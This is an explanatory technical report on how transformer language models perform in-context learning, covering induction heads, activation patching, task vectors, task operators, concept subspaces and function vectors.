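# Abstract Mechanisms of In-Context Learning Beyond Token-Level Induction Heads

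## In-context learning, attention heads and token-level copying

In-context learning is the ability of a language model to learn a task from its prompt, the text a user gives it, while its weights stay fixed. A language model is a program that predicts how a text continues. Its weights (or parameters) are the numbers, often billions of them, that training adjusts to improve those predictions. Researchers usually used to teach a model a new task by training it further on thousands of labelled examples. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) instead put the examples in the prompt, typically 10 to 100 solved cases followed by an unsolved one, and let OpenAI's model GPT-3 continue the text. This is called few-shot prompting. One-shot prompting gives a single example, and zero-shot prompting gives only an instruction. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions,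 GPT-3 scored 64.3% zero-shot, 68.0% one-shot and 71.2% few-shot. On most tasks, examples helped larger models more.

To turn those examples into an answer, a network can copy tokens, the small units of text that a model processes. This was the first mechanism that researchers worked out in detail. Later work found parts of larger models that represent a whole task, a word's meaning or an abstract rule.

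### Inside a transformer

Nearly all large language models are transformers, a design introduced in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017). A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each one into a vector, a list of numbers. In the largest version of GPT-3, each vector has 12,288 entries (*Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention*, 2026).

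The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, 96 of them in GPT-3. Each layer computes something from the vectors and adds the result to them. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the running sum at each token position the residual stream. What one layer adds stays available to every later layer unless some layer removes it. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a score, called a logit, for each token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities that sum to 1.

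A layer consists of attention, which moves information between positions, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which processes each position separately (Kamath, Ameisen et al., 2025, *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*). Any information a model uses from earlier examples in a prompt must therefore pass through attention at some point.

Attention consists of many heads working side by side. GPT-3 has 96 in each layer, so 9,216 in all. From the residual stream at each position, a head computes three shorter vectors: a query, a key and a value. Queries and keys serve for matching, and values carry the content. To update position i, the head takes the dot product of the query at i with the key at i and at every earlier position. The product is large when the two vectors point the same way. Softmax converts the products into weights A(i, j) that sum to 1, and the head adds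 a weighted mix of the values to the stream:

output at i = W × Σ A(i, j) × value(j), summed over positions j up to i

W is a fixed table of weights that belongs to the head, and a head "attends to" a token when A is large for that token. Elhage and colleagues stress that where a head attends (determined by queries and keys) is separable from what it moves (determined by values and W). A head can therefore match loosely and still copy exactly, as some heads in large models do.

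### How a token induction head works

Elhage and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic studied transformers with at most two layers and no MLPs, which were small enough that they could work out the algorithm from the weights. In the two-layer models, they found pairs of attention heads that together continue a repeated sequence. For example, if each word is one token, such a pair would continue the prompt "Dr Baker arrived. Dr" with "Baker".

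1. In the first layer, a previous-token head attends from every position to the position just before it. At "Baker", it adds to the residual stream a record that the preceding token was "Dr".
2. In the second layer, the induction head forms its query at the final "Dr" from that token. It forms its keys from the records that the first head left. The key at "Baker" encodes "Dr", so query and key match, and most of the attention goes to "Baker".
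3. The value at "Baker" carries the identity of that token. The induction head adds it to the stream at the final position, which raises the logit of "Baker".

After the sequence A B … A, an induction head makes B more likely. This works for any A and B, so the head can continue a repeated string of random tokens even if that order never appeared in training. If the current token has not appeared earlier in the context, the head attends to the first token and contributes almost nothing.

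The induction mechanism needs at least two layers because, as Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) explain in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, B and the second A have no information in common at the start. A head in the first layer can compare "Dr" with "Baker", but "Baker" does not yet carry any information about what came before it. Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues also studied a minimal transformer with two layers of one head each, and proved that, under simplifying assumptions, training moves its weights in only 19 directions. Three of those directions were enough to build the whole mechanism, one for each step above.

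Some models get the same result in another way. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) found evidence in GPT-2 of an earlier head that finds the previous copy of the current token and fetches its *position*. The induction head then shifts that position forward by one. The paper defines induction heads by what they do because their wiring is much harder to analyse in large models with MLPs. On a repeated random sequence, the head must attend to the token that should come next, and its output must raise the logit of the token it attends to.

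The usual test for the first of these properties is the induction score, also called the prefix-matching score. The experimenter draws s random tokens, writes them out twice, and measures how much attention the head pays to the right place during the second pass:

induction score = average of A(s + i, i + 1) over i = 1, …, s − 1

Position s + i holds the second copy of token i, and position i + 1 holds the token that followed the first copy. A head scores 1 if all its attention from position s + i goes to position i + 1. Using random tokens rules out heads that merely predict plausible next words. In eight small open models, *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) reports top scores between 0.869 and 0.978, against about 0.011 for a head chosen at random, so these heads are easy to find. The score measures only attention, and a separate measurement is needed to show whether the head copies the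 token it attends to.

### Two quantities under one name

Two research traditions use "in-context learning" for different measurements, and a good part of the later disagreement about induction heads comes from this.

The first measurement is few-shot accuracy, the share of test questions that a model gets right after seeing some solved examples. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) used 100 prompts per task, each with ten input-output pairs and one new input. In some tasks the answer appears in the prompt, as when the model has to pick an item from a list. Other tasks require an answer that isn't there. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (Şahin, Feucht and colleagues, 2025) gives the example "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt", where a head that can only copy tokens cannot produce the answer, "Cairo", because it is not in the prompt.

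The second is the token-loss difference. Loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual next token, so a lower loss means a better prediction. In ordinary text the loss falls as the context gets longer, and *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) charted this fall position by position. Olsson and colleagues summarized it in one number by subtracting the average loss at the 50th token from the average loss at the 500th. Yin and Steinhardt reversed the sign so that higher is better, and this report uses their convention from here on. If a model gives the true token a probability of 0.25 at position 50 and 0.37 at position 500, its losses are 1.39 and 0.99 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), and the token-loss difference is about 0.4.

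The example is close to the roughly 0.4 nats that Olsson and colleagues found in every ordinary model with more than one layer, from tiny ones up to 13 billion parameters, a result that they said puzzled them. Larger models predict better at every position, but they gain most of their lead within the first ten tokens, and this measure starts at the 50th. In Brown and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, few-shot gains generally grew with model size. A mechanism that explains the token-loss difference may therefore not explain few-shot learning, especially since Şahin and colleagues later found that the token-loss difference mostly reflects copying.

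### Testing what a head does

A high induction score shows where a head attends, but not whether the model's answer depends on that head. To test this, researchers change the head's output while the model runs and check whether the prediction changes.

The main technique is activation patching, where an activation is any number or vector that the network computes while processing a prompt. *PatchLens* (2026) describes the standard method as three runs on two prompts. For example, the prompts could be "Dr Baker arrived. Dr" and "Dr Turner arrived. Dr". The first two runs process one prompt each as normal, and the experimenter saves the activations. The third run repeats one of the prompts but replaces a single activation with the corresponding one saved from the other prompt. The table gives invented next-token probabilities for this example, where the replaced activation is the induction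 head's output at the final "Dr".

| Run | "Baker" | "Turner" |
|---|---|---|
| Baker prompt, normal | 0.80 | 0.02 |
| Turner prompt, normal | 0.02 | 0.80 |
| Turner prompt, head output from the Baker run | 0.60 | 0.15 |
| Baker prompt, head output from the Turner run | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Baker prompt, head output replaced by its average | 0.35 | 0.02 |

*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) classifies the method as a variant of causal mediation analysis, which measures how much of a cause's effect passes through an intermediate variable. Here the cause is the name in the prompt, the intermediate variable is the head, and the effect is the probability of "Baker". Changing the whole prompt from Turner to Baker raises that probability by 0.78, while changing only the head's output, as in the third row, raises it by 0.58. About three quarters of the effect can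 therefore pass through this one head.

The third row tests whether the head's output is sufficient to restore the "Baker" answer, and the fourth tests whether that output is necessary to keep it. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, warn that the two tests can give different results. If either of two heads can produce the answer alone, then restoring one brings the answer back, but disrupting only one does little harm.

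The last row is a mean ablation, which needs no second prompt. The experimenter replaces the head's output with its average over many prompts, removing whatever the head contributed about this particular text. A cruder version, zero ablation, replaces the output with zeros, but this can push later layers into states that never arise in normal use. Both kinds of ablation tend to understate a head's importance, because other heads may compensate. Heimersheim and Nanda cite one study in which this compensation replaced about 70% of the lost contribution.

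Patching can also miss components that matter, as the Baker and Turner pair shows. In both prompts, the previous-token head records at the position of the name that "Dr" came before. Copying depends on this output, but swapping it between the two runs would change almost nothing, because it is nearly the same in both. Patching only finds components that handle the difference between two prompts. Finding the previous-token head would require an ablation or a pair that differs in the first title, such as "Dr Baker arrived. Dr" and "Mr Baker arrived. Dr".

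In *Reading Without a Reader*, zeroing the top induction head hurt a synthetic copying task significantly more than zeroing random heads did in three of the small models, but the effect was weak or not significant in the GPT-2 family. Removing the MLP in the same layer did comparable or greater damage, so a head that matters for copying may not be the only component that does.

### The 2022 hypothesis

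In March 2022, Olsson and colleagues proposed that induction heads might account for most of the in-context learning in large transformers, which they measured as the token-loss difference. Besides literal copying, their proposal covered heads that find something *similar* to the current token and then predict something similar to what followed it. Their evidence, which they called preliminary and indirect, came from 34 models examined at many points during training and from more than 50,000 ablations of single heads.

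Early in training, somewhere between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens, the token-loss difference jumped from under 0.15 nats to about 0.4 and stayed there. Induction heads formed in the same window, and the overall loss curve had a visible bump. One-layer models, which cannot form induction heads, never showed the jump. Olsson and colleagues also compared predictions from before and after the jump on the opening paragraph of *Harry Potter*. Afterwards the model was better at completing "Dursleys", a name it had already seen several times. It was worse at the first "Mrs Potter", because every earlier "Mrs" had come before "Dursley" and a copying head would predict that name again.

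Still, the jump and the induction heads may appear together because they share a cause. Heads in different layers may first start working together at that point, which would make both induction heads and other mechanisms possible. Olsson and colleagues raised this possibility themselves. They also noted that they had only 14 or 15 snapshots of training for their large models, which makes the shared timing weaker evidence.

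Two interventions tested the role of induction heads more directly than the timing evidence did. The first changed the architecture so that each key could blend in the key of the preceding token, which removed the need for a previous-token head. With this change, one-layer models also made the jump in in-context learning, and two-layer models made it earlier. The second intervention zeroed heads one at a time while holding the attention patterns of the other heads fixed. In small models without MLPs, almost all of the token-loss difference came from induction heads. There were no such ablations for the full-scale models, where the compute needed to test every head grows faster than model size.

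A replication published alongside the paper suggests that the simple account of induction heads is incomplete even in small models. Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, replaced the attention of heads in two-layer models with idealised versions and measured how much of each head's usefulness remained. The idealised previous-token head recovered 99%. For the induction head, a rule that matched only exact repeats recovered about 65%, and letting it also match two preceding tokens added another 10%, which left about a quarter unexplained.

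For large models, the argument relied partly on examples. In a 13-billion-parameter model, Olsson and colleagues found heads that passed the random-token test and also did more abstract work. One, with an induction score of 0.85, was tested on the same sentence in English, French and German. It attended to the word in the earlier language whose translation should come next. Another, with a score of 0.94, was tested on lines such as "March snake: 0" and "blue cherry: 3", where the digit depends on whether the first word is a month or a colour and whether the second is an animal or a fruit. At the colon, this head put about 65% of its attention on earlier lines of the same category, even though the words often differed, compared with roughly a quarter if it had spread its attention evenly over the earlier lines.

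The paper acknowledged that these examples were anecdotal, but later work has supported looser matching of this sort. In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) examined attention heads in Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5 and found that early-layer induction heads often copy literally, while those in middle layers match more abstractly. One matched by rhyme: at "gleam" it attended to the line break after "dream", and promoted a line break. Its matching was looser than a literal induction head's, but its copying step was the same. Luger and colleagues measured the induction score on ordinary text instead of random tokens, and noted that it does not track these looser matches because it counts only identical tokens.

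Olsson and colleagues acknowledged that their evidence was weaker for larger models. They rated the evidence that induction heads supply the *majority* of in-context learning as strong and causal for small attention-only models, medium and causal for small models with MLPs, and medium and only correlational for large models. Large models also formed induction heads and made the same jump in in-context learning, by about the same amount, so the simplest guess was that the mechanism was the same. The alternative they took most seriously was that larger models, which have many more heads, also form other kinds of cooperating heads during the jump, and that above some size these together do more than the induction heads. They could not test this on their large models. Their experiments also did not measure few-shot accuracy, which Yin and Steinhardt later found to depend mainly on a different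 set of heads.

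## Task vectors, which hold a demonstrated task in one hidden state

Given the prompt "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Corn →", a language model can answer "Yellow", which copying alone could not produce. The model has to work out from two examples that the task is to name a colour, and then do this for corn. Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, proposed that transformers do these two jobs in separate layers. Early layers compress the examples into a single vector, and later layers apply that vector to the query. They called it a task vector. (Researchers who study fine-tuning already used the name for something else, the difference between a model's weights before and after training on a task.)

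If S stands for the examples and x for the query, the proposal is

model's answer to [S, x] ≈ f(x; θ(S))

where θ(S) is the task vector and f is the computation in the later layers. This makes two demands: θ must not depend on the query, and f must not use the examples except through θ. A transformer doesn't have to work like this, since every layer can attend to the whole prompt. It could instead compare the query with each example and borrow from the most similar one, much as a loosely matching induction head does. No single summary of the examples would then serve for every query.

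### Extracting a vector and using it elsewhere

In an ordinary run, the examples and the query can mix at every layer. Hendel and colleagues therefore split the process into two runs.

1. They wrote out the examples followed by a dummy query, such as "Plum →", whose answer they did not need.
2. They ran the model on this prompt and saved the hidden state at the final arrow after layer L. This state is θ. It may carry traces of "Plum", but it cannot carry anything about the real query.
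3. They started a second run on the real query alone, "Corn →", and at layer L they overwrote the arrow's hidden state with θ.
4. They let the remaining layers produce an answer. These layers could still read "Corn" at its own position, but they had no examples to attend to.

The arrow is the natural place to look for θ because the model predicts the answer from that position. Blocking the arrow's attention to the query, another way to keep the query out of θ, worked poorly. To check that θ depended little on the dummy query and the particular examples, Hendel and colleagues varied both while extracting 50 vectors per task from LLaMA 7B. Vectors for the same task lay closer together than vectors for different tasks, and each task formed its own cluster.

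They chose the layer L by trying each layer on a development set and keeping the one with the best accuracy, which was an intermediate layer in every model. The proposal predicts such a peak, because the arrow's state does not yet contain the task if L is too early, and too few layers remain to apply it if L is too late. Tikhonov, Oseledets and Tutubalina (2026), in *One Task Vector is not Enough*, found the same pattern over a much wider range of tasks. They built 3,096 few-shot tasks from a dataset of instructions, and task vectors in Llama-3-8B worked best around layer 15 of 32.

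### What the vector recovers

Hendel and colleagues tested seven open models from the LLaMA, Pythia and GPT-J families, with 2.8 to 30 billion parameters. The 18 tasks all had single-token answers and included giving the next letter of the alphabet, translating a French word, forming a plural and naming a country's capital. With the task vector, models kept about 80–90% of their few-shot accuracy, while with neither examples nor a vector they reached only 10–20%. Pythia 2.8B, the smallest model, averaged about 72% with the vector, compared with 83% with the examples.

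The averages combine tasks with very different results. Translating from English to Spanish, Pythia 2.8B scored 76% with examples but 26% with the vector. GPT-J converted letters to lowercase perfectly with examples but only 46% of the time with the vector. On the next-letter task, the vector beat the examples in several models, including Pythia 12B, where it scored 96% against 76%. A task vector is therefore a good approximation, but not an exact copy, of what the model does with the examples in view.

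These results show that θ is enough to produce the behaviour, but not that a model with examples in its prompt relies on θ, because it could also attend to the examples again in later layers. Hendel and colleagues tested this by giving the model examples of one task and injecting the vector for another. When the examples showed the next letter and the vector came from an uppercase task, the model gave the uppercase letter 77% of the time. With examples of picking the last item in a list and a vector for picking the first, it picked the first 78% of the time. With past-tense examples and a vector for "-ing" forms, it gave the "-ing" form 95% of the time.

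The list result is the least convincing of these. LLaMA 7B picks the first item 87% of the time without any examples, so erasing the "last item" state may be enough to bring that default back. The other two pairs have no such default, and for them the output mostly matched the injected vector's task, even though the later layers could still attend to the conflicting examples.

Hendel and colleagues also converted the vectors directly into logits. In LLaMA 13B, the vector for translating French gave high logits to "English" and "translate", although neither word was in the prompt. In Pythia 12B, the same method gave mostly words like "in", "and" and "the", so not every model's task vectors are readable this way.

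If models encode a task and then decode it, those that encode tasks more distinctly should perform better. Han et al., in *Emergence and Effectiveness of Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, tested this in Gemma-2 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters and Llama-3.1 models with 8 and 70 billion. How well they could identify the task from a model's hidden states predicted its few-shot performance. Further training of the earlier layers could also improve performance more than further training of the later ones, as expected if encoding is often what limits performance.

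### Why one vector may act like one example

Hendel and colleagues left open how a model builds and uses the vector. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (Dong, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) argues that an injected task vector works like a single example blended from the real ones, which implies a limit on what it can do.

Their mathematics concerns a much simpler network than a language model. Its attention has no softmax, and its tasks are random linear maps: each task is a matrix W, and each example is a pair of vectors (xᵢ, yᵢ) with yᵢ = Wxᵢ. In this setting, earlier work had shown that one attention layer can estimate W by adding up one product per example,

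W′ ∝ y₁x₁ᵀ + y₂x₂ᵀ + … + yₙxₙᵀ

and then predict W′x for the query. Here xᵀ is x written as a row, so each product yᵢxᵢᵀ is a matrix that responds to inputs resembling xᵢ by outputting a multiple of yᵢ. The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions its outputs can take. One product has rank one, and a sum of n products can have rank up to n.

Dong and colleagues then placed an arrow token between each input and output, as in a typical few-shot prompt. They proved that the training objective has solutions in which the arrow's state is a weighted blend of all the examples, with the same weights β for inputs and outputs. If X and Y are tables that hold the inputs and outputs as columns, the state contains Xβ and Yβ. Injecting it into a prompt without examples supplies one artificial example, with input Xβ and output Yβ. The sum above then shrinks to a single product:

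W′ = (Yβ)(Xβ)ᵀ

This matrix has rank one, so its output is always some multiple of Yβ, whatever the query.

A task that runs in both directions shows why this is a problem. In the prompt "a → A, B → b, c → C, D →", the model has to switch the case of each letter. Let a = (1, 0) and A = (0, 1). The example a → A contributes the product Aaᵀ, which turns a into A but sends A to zero. The example A → a contributes aAᵀ, which does the reverse. Adding the two products gives a matrix that swaps the letters correctly. But a task vector blends the examples before multiplying. With equal weights, the blended input and output are both a + A, so the resulting matrix sends both letters to a + A, an even mixture of the two cases.

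Other weights would not help, because a rank-one matrix can exchange two vectors only if they are equal or opposite. Suppose a rank-one W maps x to y and y to x. Both must be multiples of the same vector, so x = cy for some number c. Applying W to both sides gives y = cx, hence c² = 1, and y must be x or −x.

Dong and colleagues tested the prediction on Llama-7B with ten examples per prompt. The table gives accuracies for four of their tasks.

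| Task | Vector, forward only | Vector, reverse only | Few-shot, both ways | Vector, both ways |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowercase / uppercase | 0.91 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.55 |
| English / French | 0.84 | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.35 |
| Present tense / "-ing" form | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.41 |
| Singular / plural | 0.78 | 0.89 | 0.76 | 0.51 |

The letter task shows the limit most clearly. Few-shot prompting solved it perfectly, while the vector produced the right letter but got the case right only about half the time, as in the worked example. On the other tasks few-shot accuracy fell too, so task vectors don't account for all of the difficulty. The limit didn't appear on two tasks, copying a letter (0.98 with the vector) and giving an antonym (0.73, against 0.83 few-shot). Dong and colleagues match these to the two permitted cases, y = x and y = −x. It may also help that "give the opposite" is the same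 instruction in both directions, so the vector doesn't have to make the model choose between two rules.

Taken literally, the rank-one result implies that a task vector could not do the ordinary uppercase task, because a matrix whose outputs all point the same way cannot turn both a into A and b into B. Yet the task vector did this task 91% of the time. A language model's trained weights already relate each letter to its capital, and the model has softmax attention and MLPs, which the theory leaves out. The experiments are good evidence that one vector carries too little information for some tasks, but weaker evidence that rank is the reason.

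Real models provide some support for the blending step. Dong and colleagues measured which connections between tokens most affected the prediction, and found that the final arrow drew on the answers of all the examples at layer 12, just before the best layer for injection. The proposed remedy, injecting several vectors, helped less than the theory might suggest. On two-way tasks with four examples in the prompt, Llama-13B scored 67.2% without an injected vector, 70.4% with one at the last arrow, and 72.5% with a different one at every arrow.

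### Tasks that spread over layers and positions

The two-way tasks are somewhat artificial, but single vectors also fall short on more natural ones. In Tikhonov and colleagues' large collection of tasks, the vectors' effectiveness varied considerably by task type, and complex tasks relied on several vectors for different subtasks.

These vectors can form at different depths. *Internal Chain-of-Thought* (2025) studies two-step tasks by cutting off the model's access to the examples from a chosen layer onward. Varying that layer showed that the model learned the two steps in different layers. Vectors taken from the final token of the composite prompts also transferred to the separate subtasks. *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025) reports that a transferable vector loses influence when the context moves on to an independent subtask, and that models spread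 the task over more of their activations when they must track a changing state.

A single hidden state at the last arrow can lack this kind of information even if the model has represented the task well. Several proposals from 2026 therefore keep more than one vector or let the intervention depend on the query.

### Task operators, which rescale as well as add

Xiong, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Capturing In-Context Learning Dynamics with Task Operators*, started from what examples do to one attention head. Divide the positions it attends to into example tokens and all other tokens, and let w be the share of attention on the others. If the examples were hidden from the head, softmax would scale up the remaining weights until they summed to 1, and the head would output some vector u′. With the examples visible, the output is

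u = w u′ + b

where b is the weighted sum of the values at the example tokens. If 70% of a head's attention goes to the examples, then w = 0.3, and the head keeps 30% of u′ and adds b. An ordinary task vector has no counterpart to w at each head.

The equation is exact for any attention head, including one that copies tokens, so it isn't evidence for a particular mechanism. Xiong and colleagues' empirical claim comes from replacing w and b, which change with the query, with their averages over other queries from the same task. A task operator is the collection of these averages for every head in every layer, with separate values for fixed template tokens, query words and generated tokens. In a run without examples, they multiplied each head's output by its average w and added its average b. Averaging removes any lookup in which a head selects the example most relevant to a particular query,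 so if the operator still works, the task cannot depend much on such lookups.

The table compares operators with task vectors and with function vectors, which sum the outputs of selected attention heads. It shows accuracy in percent for Qwen3-8B, and each method uses eight examples.

| Task | No examples | Task vector | Function vector | Task operator | Few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | 0.0 | 49.2 | 36.7 | 67.2 | 68.8 |
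| Reversing a sequence | 0.0 | 9.4 | 21.1 | 60.2 | 67.2 |
| Removing duplicates | 0.0 | 9.4 | 57.0 | 65.6 | 76.6 |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 58.8 | 73.7 | 63.6 | 78.6 | 90.8 |
| MATH500 (competition maths) | 19.0 | 26.0 | 22.4 | 50.6 | 61.2 |

The operator came closest to few-shot accuracy on all five, although the function vector was not far behind at removing duplicates. On two Llama models, the gains disappeared for MATH500 and for GPQA, a set of hard science questions. Examples barely helped there either. Llama-3.1-8B scored 27.6% on MATH500 without examples, 28.8% with them, and 25.4% with the operator. Xiong and colleagues see this as a sign that the operator imitates few-shot learning faithfully, including its failures. However, the imitation isn't always close, since Llama-3.2-3B reversed 31.3% of sequences correctly with the operator and only 21.9% with the examples.

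Much of the advantage seems to come from where the operator acts. In Qwen3-4B, restricting it to the template tokens, the fixed tokens around the query, left translation at 67.2% but cut reversal from 39.1% to 7.8%. The examples therefore affect translation almost entirely through these tokens, while in reversal they also change how the model processes the query's own words and the answer it is generating. *Two Vectors Replace In-Context Demos* (2026) describes a method that makes a similar division but trains its vectors instead of extracting them. The method uses one vector for the final prompt token and answer cue and another for the rest of the prompt, and the paper attributes its gains to this separation.

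The evidence that rescaling itself matters is harder to interpret. Xiong and colleagues tried scaling without addition and addition without scaling at the template tokens, refitting the parameters each time. Either alone scored zero on all five lexical and algorithmic tasks, while the combination scored 67.2% on translation and 100% on uppercase. But a plain task vector reached 92.2% on uppercase in the same model without scaling. Addition alone probably scored zero because shifting every layer at once did damage, so the result doesn't show that a fixed vector is useless. On GSM8K, scaling alone at the template tokens did as well as the combination (79.8% against 79.6%).

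### Judging a vector by the model's whole prediction

All these comparisons use accuracy, which depends only on the model's top answer. Suppose a model gives "positive" a probability of 0.9 and "negative" 0.1 when the prompt contains examples, but 0.6 and 0.4 when a task vector replaces them. Both methods choose "positive", so they count as equally accurate, even though the task vector reproduces the model's confidence poorly.

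Kwon, Choi and Sohn (2026), in *Distributional Alignment as a Criterion for Designing Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, proposed to measure this mismatch with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another:

d = average over queries of Σ P_few-shot(c) × log [P_few-shot(c) / P_vector(c)]

The sum runs over the possible labels c. In the example above, d is about 0.23, and it would be zero if the two predictions matched exactly. Computing d requires only the model's own few-shot predictions, not correct answers. Kwon and colleagues applied the measure to four extraction methods on four classification benchmarks, using two models and 20 random sets of 30 examples. Sets that gave a lower d usually gave higher accuracy, and most of the correlations exceeded 0.6 in magnitude. This relation should not hold where few-shot prompting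 does badly, as on Hendel and colleagues' next-letter task, because a vector can then gain accuracy by producing predictions that differ from the few-shot ones.

Kwon and colleagues then designed a method to keep the mismatch small. For 256 unlabelled queries, they recorded the model's last-layer hidden state with and without the examples. They then used ridge regression, a form of linear fitting that penalises large coefficients, to fit a matrix that predicts the difference between the two states from the state without examples. For a new query, they multiplied its state by this matrix and added the result to the state. On LLaMA-2-13B, the method averaged 79.5% over eight benchmarks, against 70.2% for the best earlier vector method, 83.0% for few-shot prompting and 59.2% with no examples. The linear map's success is consistent with *Task Vectors, Learned Not Extracted* (Yang et al., 2026),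 which found that a task vector's effect travels through the later layers in a largely linear way despite the nonlinear steps.

Despite its name, Linear Task Vector stores a matrix for each task and computes a different vector for each query, so the rank-one limit does not apply to it. A matrix fitted to 256 queries can have rank up to 256. But the method acts on the last layer, after the rest of the model's computation, so it provides little evidence about where the model represents a task.

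Kwon and colleagues extracted the correction from Qwen-2.5-72B and applied it to Qwen-2.5-7B. The small model's average rose from 73.6% with its own correction to 80.0%, level with the large model's. On TREC, a question-classification benchmark where the large model was the worse few-shot learner, the transfer lowered the small model's score by 13 points. Small models may be able to carry out these tasks and fall short mainly in inferring them from examples. But the same caution applies here, since a correction this close to the output could just pass on the larger model's answers.

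### Concept subspaces

A hidden state in Llama-3-8B has 4,096 dimensions, and a task probably doesn't need them all. *In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning* (Tang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) looks for a small set of directions, a subspace, that carries the task. The paper motivates this search with a linear regression model in which tasks differ along only a few directions. In that model, the main error in estimating the task depends on the number of those directions, not the size of the whole space.

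The experiment used prompts for 34 factual relations, such as country to capital, with 12 examples in each prompt. Corrupted versions kept the format but made the examples inconsistent, for instance by shuffling the answers. The experiment focused on layer 30 of 32, where patching in the full hidden state from a clean run restored almost all of the lost accuracy. The subspace came from measuring how hidden states varied together with the output vectors of the correct answers, the vectors the model uses to score those tokens. Seventy-three directions accounted for 98% of this shared variation.

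They then patched only these directions from the clean run into the corrupted one. Accuracy rose from 40.0% to 60.5%, against 66.0% for the clean prompt, so 1.8% of the dimensions closed 78.8% of the gap. Patching the other 4,023 dimensions closed none of it. They also transplanted the subspace from a run on one relation into a run on another. The model switched to the transplanted relation in 58.8% of cases, compared with 2.3% for a random subspace of equal size and 3.3% for one taken from an unrelated task. Qwen2.5-7B gave a similar result, with 45 of its 3,584 dimensions closing 83.7% of the gap. Choosing between French and Spanish as the output language depended less on the subspace. In Llama-3-8B, patching 92 dimensions closed 40.5% of the gap, while patching the full state closed 72.0%.

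The remaining dimensions also carry some information about the task, despite the 0% result. When Tang and colleagues injected each part into a run without examples, the remaining dimensions alone gave 39% accuracy when taken from a one-example prompt and 58% when taken from a 12-example prompt. The small subspace gave 51% and about 66%.

It is also doubtful that the subspace holds the *task*. Tang and colleagues fitted it to the output vectors of the correct answers, two layers before the end, and the clean run contained the same query as the corrupted one. The patch could therefore restore "Paris" rather than the instruction to name a capital. Within the subspace, hidden states grouped by relation and not by whether the prompt was symbolic, conversational or a question, which gives their reading some support. But answers to one relation also resemble each other, as capitals do, and this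 could produce the same groups. Taking the clean state from a prompt with a dummy query, as Hendel and colleagues did, would keep the task and remove the answer.

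## Function vectors and the attention heads that write them

A task vector is a whole hidden state, so it can also contain information unrelated to the task. In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) looked for the attention heads that write the task information into the hidden state. In GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters and 448 heads, about ten heads were enough for most tasks. The sum of these heads' average outputs on prompts for one task is that task's function vector (FV). Adding this vector to the residual stream often makes the model perform the task without any examples.

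### How to build a function vector

The steps below use the task of giving a word's opposite, with prompts such as "hot: cold, tall: short, wet:".

1. Run the model on 100 prompts for the task, each with ten correct examples and a query that the model answers correctly. Record the vector that each head adds to the residual stream at the final token, and average it over the prompts. Averaging keeps what the prompts share and blurs out the particular queries and answers.
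2. Write 25 new prompts with shuffled labels, such as "hot: short, tall: cold, wet:". These still show the format and the kind of word wanted, but the outputs no longer have any systematic relation to the inputs.
3. Run the model on a shuffled prompt while replacing one head's output at the final token with that head's average from step 1. Record how much the probability of the right answer ("dry") rises.
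4. Repeat this for every head, shuffled prompt and task. A head's mean gain is its FV score.
5. Select the heads with the highest scores and add up their average outputs for the task. The sum is the function vector.
6. Add the vector to the residual stream at the final token of a new prompt, about a third of the way through the model (layer 9 of 28 in GPT-J).

In symbols, let a(h, p) be the output of head h on prompt p, and let y be the right answer:

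ā(h, t) = average of a(h, p) over the correct prompts p for task t

FV score of h = average of [P(y | shuffled prompt, output of h set to ā(h, t)) − P(y | shuffled prompt)]

v(t) = Σ ā(h, t), summed over the selected heads

The second line averages over all tasks and prompts, so every task uses the same set of heads. The vectors differ between tasks because these heads write different outputs for each one.

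In this example with invented numbers, the model's vectors have only two entries. On two correct antonym prompts, head A writes (0.5, 0.0) and (0.3, 0.2), so its average is (0.4, 0.1). The table shows the probability of the right answer on two shuffled prompts.

| Head replaced | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Mean gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.20 | – |
| A | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.05 |
| B | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.03 |
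| C | 0.10 | 0.19 | −0.005 |

Heads A and B score highest, so the function vector is the sum of their average outputs. If A's average is (0.4, 0.1) and B's is (0.2, 0.5), the function vector is (0.6, 0.6). Adding it to a residual stream of (1.0, −0.3) gives (1.6, 0.3), which the later layers take as input.

The best head in GPT-J scored roughly 0.053, so no single head restores the task. Todd and colleagues used 10 heads for GPT-J, 20 for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and 100 for the 70-billion one. These heads sit in several layers, so adding their sum at one layer is a simplification, but it worked about as well as adding each head's average at its own layer.

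*Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) removes the details of a particular query without averaging over many prompts. It predicts a head's output from the head's average behaviour on ordinary text, then subtracts this prediction from its actual output. The remainder can act as a function vector, and a single prompt can be enough to obtain it.

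### What the heads read from the examples

From the final token, the top heads attend mainly to the example outputs, such as "cold" and "short". Induction heads attend in a similar way, and a few of the top heads also score highly on the induction test.

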